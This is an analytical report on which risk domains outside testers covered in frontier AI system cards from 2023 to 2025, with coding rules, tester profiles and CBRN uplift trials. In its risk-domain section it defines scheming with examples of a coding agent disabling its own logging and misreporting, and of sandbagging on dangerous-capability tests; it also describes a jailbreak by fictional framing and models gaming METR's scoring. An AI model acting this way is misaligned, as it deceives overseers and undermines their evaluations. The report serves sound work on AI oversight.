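# Which risk domains outside testers covered in frontier AI system cards, 2023–2025

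## System cards and the organisations that test models from outside

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The company's own staff do most of the testing, but outside research groups, specialist firms, academics and government institutes also test the model for particular dangers, often getting access before the public does. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers differed widely in which dangers they let outsiders test for and how much they reported about the results.

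System cards descend from an academic proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), for short documents that report a model's test results separately for different groups of people, for instance by race, sex or skin type. Its two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it appended a much longer document, the GPT-4 System Card, to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and acknowledged that it drew on model cards. "System" refers to the wider product, so the card covered OpenAI's usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. It also compared an early version of GPT-4 with the launched version to show the effect of the added protections.

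Developers have never settled on one name for these documents. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter comparison of the formats, contrasts OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which describes a product that routes each request to one of several models, with Anthropic's cards, which cover a dated version of a model and the decision to release it. Google and Meta publish "model cards", and DeepSeek publishes technical reports. These documents all serve the same purpose, and "system card" can refer to any of them.

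### Who decides what goes in

The developer writes the card and chooses its contents. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose the areas for expert testing based on risks it had seen in earlier models and uses that were attracting growing public interest. It engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and healthcare, and acknowledged bias in that selection. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its recruitment method probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

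Outside testers' findings also reach the card through the company that writes it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed the companies about this for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI answered that its testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need its approval before they publish, and that it has the final say on which excerpts of their reports appear in a card. It later printed extracts from the contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and the tester's own work. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published full reports after this review, so the clause does not prevent publication in practice. But someone who reads only the card cannot tell what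 an excerpt leaves out. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 used a different arrangement, in which the testing group Apollo Research worded the summary of its own results.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, regards this discretion as normal. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says companies may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risk. They may do so in a system card, and may redact information for reasons such as trade secrets and security. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The state enacted the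 law in late September 2025, too late to affect most models released in 2023–2025.

### The six risk domains

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the worry is that a model could give non-experts expert help. Someone who could never have made a nerve agent from a textbook might manage it with an assistant that explains why each attempt failed. In the cyberattack domain, the typical case is a criminal of modest skill who uses a model to write convincing phishing emails or find the weak point in a hospital's network.

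Autonomy and AI research covers what a model can do without human direction. It might rent servers and copy itself onto them, or do so much of the research on its own successors that the human staff lose track of what is changing. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it. A coding agent would be scheming if it switched off the logging of its own work and then reported that all went normally. So would a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities and fails it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

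Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep users from reaching abilities the model has. They fail when, for example, a user rewrites a refused request as a scene in a novel and the model then provides the instructions it had refused to give. A model can score very high on a test of weapons knowledge and still have safeguards that hold, or score low and have safeguards that fail, so the two need separate tests. The last domain, societal harms, includes biased answers, political persuasion and chatbots that encourage a lonely teenager's delusions. OpenAI found, for example, that some versions of GPT-4 hedged on whether women should be allowed to vote.

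Companies give some of the six domains higher standing than others. Anthropic, describing its own process, listed formal capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger stricter security) only for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. It studied cybersecurity, discrimination, child safety and election integrity without such thresholds.

### The main outside testers

Outside testers use evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a structured test with set tasks and scoring, which the tester can repeat on the next model. Red-teaming is an open-ended search, by people or programs, for ways to make the model behave harmfully. A few organisations appear repeatedly in the cards, and most have a speciality.

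METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models for autonomy. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and announced its new name in December 2023, which is why the GPT-4 card uses "ARC" throughout. In that first test, the team examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided, and concluded that it probably could not yet. METR's best-known measure since then is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR has usually had only short periods of access, such as 15 days with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In March 2026 it carried out what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's systems,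 staff and documents. Before that, outside evaluators had largely tested models through an external interface.

Apollo Research tests for scheming. It usually gives a model a goal and a setting in which deceiving the people in charge would help the model reach that goal, then records what the model does. It examined an early snapshot of Claude 4 for sabotage, and o3 and o4-mini for strategic deception.

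SecureBio works on biological risk, and OpenAI cites its Virology Capabilities Test as one of the outside benchmarks in its assessments. Irregular, an Israeli company, works on cyberattack risk and has raised $80 million from investors (SecurityWeek, *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*). Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives the company's former name as Pattern Labs, which system cards from before the name change use. For o3 and o4-mini, it set three types of challenge: evading detection, attacking a simulated network, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

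The other two are government bodies with wider remits. The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* grouped its priorities under four headings: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems, and safeguards. Scheming had no separate heading, but the work on autonomous systems included behaviour that might limit human oversight. The institute tests in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, staff probe by hand for a week or two. The most serious cases get full expert red-teaming, and sometimes trials with human participants, over several weeks. As a state body, the institute can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. It does not offer its results as certification, because it considers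 the science too young to support a confident verdict that a system is safe.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so "AISI" in an older card can mean either institute. CAISI tested o3 and o4-mini for cyber and biological capabilities. The two institutes between them tested Claude 4 for CBRN, cyber and autonomous capabilities.

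### What the companies promised

No law required developers to give these organisations access when GPT-4 came out, but companies did make promises against which coverage can fairly be judged. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set in July 2023, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the primary text, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promise that both their own staff and outsiders will red-team their models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, including biological and cyber risks. They are to draw on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases within scope.

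They also promised "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. This list covers the six domains fairly well, but it does not name nuclear weapons and omits scheming entirely. Safeguards are mentioned mainly in connection with research, information sharing and bug bounties.

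The commitments do not explicitly require external red-teaming in each area, so a company that used outsiders for biology and only its own staff for cyber could argue that it had kept its word. They apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new releases, including the safety evaluations they had conducted, but to disclose dangerous-capability results only as far as was responsible. They did not promise to say which tests outsiders had run.

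At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The second set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories affirmed "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats".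 Their risk assessments should also "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the text gives "independent third-party evaluators" and governments as examples of outside evaluators. In the eighth and last paragraph, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The words "if at all" mean that a company could sign, use no outside testers, explain that it had used none, and still comply with that paragraph. The Seoul text also doesn't list domains to test, since each company was to define its severe risks in its own safety framework. One early commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, regretted that the text did not mention scheming, alignment or control. Although Seoul brought in more companies, the 2023 list is therefore a better standard for judging which domains outside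 testers should have covered.

### How much room outside tests get

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted pages in the then-current cards as part of its safety index.

| Card | Total pages | Frontier risk evaluations | External evaluations | External share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Opus and Sonnet) | 122 | 36 | 2 | 1.6% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 | 3% |

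Anthropic published by far the longest card but devoted the smallest share of it to external evaluations. OpenAI's card was about a quarter as long but had more than twice as many pages on them. FLI recorded no pages on external evaluations for Meta's Llama 4, no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's technical report on R1, and no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3.

Page counts are a crude measure because they don't show how hard anyone tested. Part of the Claude 4 imbalance comes from the 29 pages Anthropic spent on its own alignment assessment, which few rivals attempted. Some outside work also appears elsewhere, such as METR's separate report on o3. The government institutes' work is harder to trace. For both Claude 4 and the OpenAI models, FLI listed what the British and American institutes had tested for, but entered "No details" under details of the testing. In its half page, Google mentioned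 outside testers for CBRN risks but did not name them.

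## When a risk domain counts as externally tested

Developers use phrases like "external testing" loosely. They may mean that a specialist firm spent two weeks attacking the model, or that a few biologists advised on what to ask it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how to run outside evaluations, what they should cover or how to disclose the results. Comparing system cards from different companies therefore requires a fixed rule for what counts as external testing.

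### The counting rule

Each case is one release paired with one risk domain. The sample covers 27 releases from 2023–2025 and six domains, for a total of 162 cases.

| Developer | Releases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini (one shared card), GPT-5, GPT-5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
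| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2, 3.1, 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3, 4, 4.1 |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 (Zhipu), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) |

Counting external tests by release avoids mistaking a partnership for a test. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote that many people in AI safety believed METR had standing access to the big companies' unreleased models. As far as he could tell from public information, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and had received no special access since then.

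A domain counts as externally tested if, before release, someone outside the company examined the model itself for dangers in that domain. Each case gets one of five labels.

| Label | What the published documents show |
|---|---|
| Reported | A named outside tester and at least one finding |
| Named only | A named outside tester but no finding |
| Unnamed | Outside testing by people or groups the developer does not identify |
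| Internal only | Tests by the developer's own staff and nobody else |
| None documented | No test in the domain |

If several outsiders tested the same domain, the case takes the highest label any of them earns. "None documented" means only that no tests were published, since the developer may still have run them.

The "unnamed" label covers a common practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes practice as of December 2025, found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and some omit their names, so nobody can follow up with them. Zhipu also withheld names in its response to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It ticked the box for having commissioned outside tests, then wrote that it intended to share its model with independent organisations and preferred "not to disclose their identities". A stated intention is weak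 evidence that any test had taken place, although Zhipu also reported giving an evaluator more than three weeks of access. xAI answered no to the same question.

In this report, "outside" testers are those the developer does not employ, whether or not it pays them. The survey's question was stricter, asking about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes, although it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, some of whom decline it. Taken literally, the survey's wording would therefore exclude many of the best-known testers.

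A test counts only if it happens before release, because that is when a bad result can most easily change the developer's plans and when outsiders depend on the developer for access. METR published an evaluation of DeepSeek R1 in March 2025, but the model had been public since January, so the evaluation does not affect R1's labels.

This condition excludes testing done after release, which mostly affects the results for societal harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources from after release, 211 of them wholly by third parties. It found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. An "internal only" label for societal harms therefore means that the company showed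 no sign of inviting outsiders to test the model before release, though many may have examined it afterwards.

A pre-release test counts even if it was reported only outside the system card, because excluding it would understate what outside testers did. Such tests are marked to show where they were reported, so that readers don't assume the card disclosed them. A test that the card covers needs no mark, even if the tester also published its own account, as Irregular did for o3 and o4-mini.

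### Red-teaming, advice and review

External evaluation and external red-teaming both give outsiders access to the model, but evaluation involves far more preparation. Stein-Perlman estimates in AI Lab Watch that each expert in external red-teaming spends about 10 hours on the model, while the team behind an external evaluation has spent about 10,000 hours developing its tests.

Both figures are his own estimates, and he cites nothing for them. They also measure different things, because 10 hours is one person's time on one model, whereas a team can reuse a suite of tests on every later model. Total red-teaming time also grows with the number of testers. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mentions more than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4o, who had access to various snapshots of the model over several months. At 10 hours each, they would have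 spent more than 1,000 hours.

I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, then, but the distinction matters for reading a card.

If an expert gets nothing dangerous out of a model in a short session, it is hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the expert ran out of time. Red-teaming by outsiders still counts towards the "externally tested" label, because the outsiders did examine the model and the 2023 White House commitments explicitly included external red-teaming. If a label rests on red-teaming alone, the method should be listed beside it.

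OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming, a term it reserves for attacks on safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing". For GPT-5, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer even harmful requests. They then scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Because outsiders tested the model directly, this probing also counts as external testing.

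A risk domain does not count as externally tested if outside experts only advised the developer. An expert who tells a developer which pathogens to worry about, or helps to write the test questions, has not examined the model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of help "supplementation", where outside specialists design tests for the company's internal use.

A bug bounty, in which a company pays members of the public for each flaw they report, does not count as external testing of a risk domain. The company learns about the successful attacks but usually not how many people tried and failed, or how hard they tried. If no one reports a flaw, the safeguards could be strong, or the prize could be too small to attract much effort.

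Independent review of a company's own tests is harder to classify, because it can be more demanding than a quick test. The Frontier Model Forum lists three forms of review under "confirmation". In replication, outsiders rerun the developer's tests, which counts as external testing if they run them on the model. In a methodology review, they check whether the tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, and in a holistic review, they check whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion. These two forms don't count, because a reviewer can do both without running the model. The Forum notes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test.

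Such a review can improve a developer's own test, as it did for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which is not in the sample. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack, and ran the test itself. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the retraining process in response.

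Company-wide audits are even further removed from testing a risk domain. Illinois's SB 315, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law. An auditor could complete this audit without testing a model in any of the six domains.

### Four borderline cases

Developers often run a benchmark that an outside group wrote. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) used 350 SecureBio questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. This counts as "internal only" unless outsiders also ran their own tests. Outside authorship prevents the company from setting itself easy questions, but the company still chooses the model version, the prompts and the number of attempts, and decides whether to publish the score. It can also alter the benchmark, as OpenAI did in the same card when it made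 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse harder by converting them to open-ended ones. The same SecureBio benchmark would count as an outside test if SecureBio's staff ran it on an unreleased model.

Sometimes an outside firm grades a trial that the developer designed, as the consultancy Deloitte did for an Anthropic trial on biological weapons. Such a trial also counts as "internal only", with a note about the grading. Independent grading makes it harder for a company to grade its own results too generously, but the developer still chooses the task, the participants and the score that would cause alarm.

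Government institutes often test a model and keep the findings private. The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It aimed to publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. By contrast, ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default.

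A domain gets the label "named only" when a government institute tested it but the results are private. "Internal only" would leave out a real test by a capable outsider, and "reported" would credit the card with a result that readers cannot see. The developer must still say which model and domain the institute tested. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models under colour names such as "red" and "purple", according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Outsiders could not match the colours to releases, so those results cannot support a label for any of the models.

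Outsiders often test an early checkpoint rather than the final model. METR, for example, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. We count such tests but mark them as tests of early checkpoints. Developers often keep training until shortly before launch, so requiring the final version would exclude much of the pre-release testing. How well the results carry over depends on the domain. Further training is more likely to add abilities than to remove them, so an early finding of danger in biology or cyberattack probably still applies at launch, while an early finding of no danger is less reliable. Results on scheming and safeguards are less likely to carry over, because the last rounds of training and the filters added at the end can change how a model behaves without changing what it can do.

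### Coding the o3 and o4-mini card

The card that OpenAI published for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 exercises most of these rules.

| Domain | Outside testers | Outside findings in the card | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | US institute (biological), UK institute (chemical and biological) | None | Named only |
| Cyberattack | Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | From Pattern Labs | Reported |
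| Autonomy and AI research | METR, UK institute | From METR, on early checkpoints | Reported |
| Scheming | Apollo Research | From Apollo | Reported |
| Safeguards | UK institute, on an early version | None | Named only |
| Societal harms | Unidentified red-teamers, on images | Ranking of models by perceived safety | Unnamed |

The card mentions no outside test for radiological or nuclear risks, so the CBRN label is broader than the outside testing. OpenAI published detailed biology results, but its own staff produced them, partly with the SecureBio questions and partly with others that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Apollo gave findings on scheming but withheld the detailed results of its strategic deception tests, which were still private. Scheming still counts as "reported" because that requires only one finding.

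In its section on safeguards, OpenAI also describes about a thousand hours of red-teaming on biological risk, which produced 309 unsafe conversations for testing a new monitor. It does not say whether the red-teamers were outsiders, but biological risk counts as externally tested either way because of the British institute's test.

The coding of societal harms is the least certain. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers an interface that showed anonymised responses from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final versions of o3 and o4-mini side by side. The red-teamers held conversations that included images, looked for answers they considered unsafe, and picked the least safe one. They tended to rate the new models as safer than o1. Societal harms is coded "unnamed" because this was outside testing for harmful content. However, the exercise had no stated focus on bias, persuasion or mental health, and OpenAI ran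 the bias tests itself. A reader who sees the exercise as a test of refusals would move it to safeguards and code societal harms "internal only".

Only cyberattack and scheming keep their labels however the borderline cases are decided. If an outside benchmark run by the developer counted, CBRN would rise to "reported". If tests of early versions did not count, autonomy would fall to "named only", because METR's findings would drop out and only the British institute's unpublished work would remain. Safeguards would also fall, to "internal only".

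The list of outside testers that OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute matches the table in the first five domains. It includes none for societal harms, but the institute asked only about the dangers that a company prioritises.

### What the labels cannot show

Evaluation reports mostly omit the details needed to judge how much a "reported" finding is worth. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading models from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. It scored each report on nine features, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The scores measure how fully the reports described the evaluations, not how good the evaluations were.

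The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They scored badly on access and resources (0.35), which covers how deeply testers could get into the system and how much time and computing power they had. Only 7 of the 20 specified any of this. The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, meaning how the developer selected the testers, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Three reports disclosed something about this, mostly contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison. None stated what change to the model would make its results out of date.

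Outside testers disclosed no more about integrity than developers did. All seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero on it, so the tester's own report may not fill the gap in the card. The study's sample is small, its scale is coarse, and it ends before o3, Claude 4 and GPT-5. Its authors acknowledge some of these limits.

Two "reported" cases can therefore rest on very different tests. One team may have had weeks of access to the model without filters, while another had a few days with the public product. The label also doesn't show whether the finding still applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the same checkpoint can carry different risks after a company changes its filters, its tools or the instructions it gives the model.

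A label also doesn't show how rigorous the testing was. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the system's abilities and the checks for misleading scores. Its examples show how much these can matter. When the British institute raised the budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had gamed the scoring, but either result would be labelled "reported".

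## Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

System cards treat CBRN weapons as one domain, but nearly all the outside findings in them concern biology. Anthropic says it concentrates on biological risks because they have the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It relies on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very little of their work is public.

### Expert red-teaming in 2023

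In the earliest outside tests, experts held conversations with a model. OpenAI recruited specialists in chemistry and nuclear risk, among others, to test GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* later cited the GPT-4 system card as evidence that testers could get such models to share information related to creating biological threats. Such a finding shows that a model can give a dangerous answer, but not how much that answer would help someone who already has a search engine. The same post argues that the right measure of risk is improvement over existing resources.

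In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported on a longer project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model, through a private interface without the monitoring on the public product. The post did not name the experts or the version of Claude. That December, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to red-team its models. Gryphon had begun such work in February 2023, so the two accounts very probably describe the same project.

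Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that might hold back an attacker. It asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Anthropic concluded that the added danger was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and might become real within two to three years.

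Neither account ties the work to a particular release, so under the counting rule it can't support a label for Claude 2, which Anthropic launched in the same month as its post. Casagrande said red-teaming could not establish whether the information was enough to enable an attack, or whether a library would have been just as useful, and that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to find out.

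### SecureBio and the government institutes

By 2025 developers were relying much more on tests they could repeat on each new model. SecureBio wrote many of them. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves practical problems in virology experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a later model, reports that the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. In the hardest version, the model gets a point only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

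Human experts averaged 22.1% on this version, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that they answered questions within their own specialities. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.1%. By the time of the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, all of Anthropic's recent models had exceeded the expert score, so the company no longer used the test to rule out danger and kept it mostly to compare models.

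The Opus 4 card describes four evaluations that SecureBio wrote or helped to write, but none that it ran. Anthropic ran these tests itself. Developers share SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, so cards often name SecureBio only because it wrote the questions.

For GPT-5, SecureBio tested the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists four sets of questions, on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and "world class biology", which covers very rare expert knowledge. SecureBio also set longer tasks and red-teamed the model by hand, according to Future of Life Institute evidence from November 2025. OpenAI gave its outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and gave at least one of them a helpful-only version. The longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. OpenAI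 wrote a summary of each tester's findings and let the tester check it for factual accuracy.

The table covers every OpenAI and Anthropic release in the sample from April to November 2025.

| Release | Outside testers of CBRN capability | Weapons covered | Outside findings in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | US institute; UK institute | Biological; chemical and biological | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | Deloitte; an unnamed expert; US and UK institutes | Biological; "CBRN" for the institutes | From Deloitte and the expert, none from the institutes |
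| GPT-5 | SecureBio; an expert panel; CAISI; UK institute | Biological; chemical and biological for the institutes | OpenAI's summaries |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI; an unnamed expert | Biological | From the expert, none separately from CAISI |

The institutes have published more elsewhere. US AISI (2024) issued a full report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested jointly with its British counterpart. The tests covered biology, among other subjects.

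For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave CAISI a one-week window, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. CAISI examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and original ideas for biological threats, but the card does not report what it found. The card's overview says only that red-teaming by "various third parties" showed some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections. An unnamed expert, who had two days, judged some of the model's ideas credible and saw fewer critical errors than before. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. The domain is labeled "named only" because the card gives no separate finding from a named tester.

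SecureBio's results have since become easier to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card, from 2026, has separate sections for the biology evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI, and SecureBio publishes its own reports. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

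In another pre-release report, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on SecureBio's human-pathogen and molecular-biology tests, but scored higher than the new model on the questions they answered. The version of the model matters because a tester who has only the public one can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

### The weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4

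Measuring uplift requires a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't, because a test score shows only what the model knows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) assessed seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic.

Anthropic hired participants through the outside firms SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

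| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant also made critical errors. In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk and a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule out danger. The company released the model under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which has stricter safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons.

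The caution was reasonable because a ratio from groups this small is unreliable. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have produced a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic also warned that the single figure may make a written plan seem a much better guide to real danger than it is, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

The trial counts as internal testing with outside grading because Anthropic commissioned it, provided the model, set the thresholds and interpreted the result. Outsiders supplied the participants and the grades, and the card refers to the rubric as Deloitte's.

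CBRN for Opus 4 still counts as "reported" because Deloitte's biosecurity staff also examined the model directly, in three days of extended conversations with the standard and helpful-only versions. They found that the model substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. A separate expert spent two days examining helpful-only snapshots and thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree.

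Deloitte also wrote 33 questions on biological weapons and helped develop the long virology tasks. Much of the outside evidence in the card therefore depends on one firm's judgement of what makes biological assistance dangerous.

For Opus 4.5, Deloitte designed a harder trial, in which PhD-level experts planned a demanding virology procedure. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important signal. The results, 1.97 and 5.8, met neither threshold. Anthropic described both thresholds as highly conservative and decided that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards, the next level up.

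Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards after a result just under the threshold in May 2025, but not after a result even closer to the threshold in November. The two decisions are not strictly comparable, because the November one concerned ASL-4, which covers substantial help to state weapons programmes, and Anthropic had other evidence that Opus 4.5 fell short of that. But in both cases Anthropic alone decided how to treat the result, regardless of how much of the trial outsiders had run.

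### Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Outside testers covered chemical weapons for at least four releases in the sample: GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5. The cards for o3 and Opus 4 give no results from this testing. OpenAI's framework puts biology and chemistry in a single category. The *GPT-5 System Card* announced that OpenAI would treat the model's reasoning version as "High capability" in that category, but the classification alone does not show how much of the concern was about chemistry.

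Anthropic runs no specific chemical tests for its safety framework. In the Opus 4 card, it said that chemical risk analysis by the British and American institutes informed its views. The corresponding passages in the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cards no longer mention the institutes and refer only to "some mitigations" and to monitoring. In both cards, Anthropic still says that it relies on partners for chemical assessments, but it doesn't name them or report what they found.

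Outside testers covered radiological and nuclear risks even less. Apart from the nuclear risk expert who tested GPT-4, the main outside tester is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024 to evaluate Claude models for both risks. The British and American institutes also assessed Opus 4 for "CBRN" risks, but it is unclear from the card whether their tests went beyond biology and chemistry.

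The NNSA arrangement differs from the rest of outside testing because Anthropic runs no radiological or nuclear tests of its own, so the agency has no company results to check. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, which the company uses to develop safeguards and does not publish. A private firm could hardly do this work, since judging how dangerous a nuclear answer is can require knowledge that governments keep secret. But the public has to trust both the agency's testing and the company's response to it.

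The cards for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 describe the partnership in almost the same words, and none reports that NNSA tested that model before release. A partnership is not a test under the counting rule, so it gets no label.

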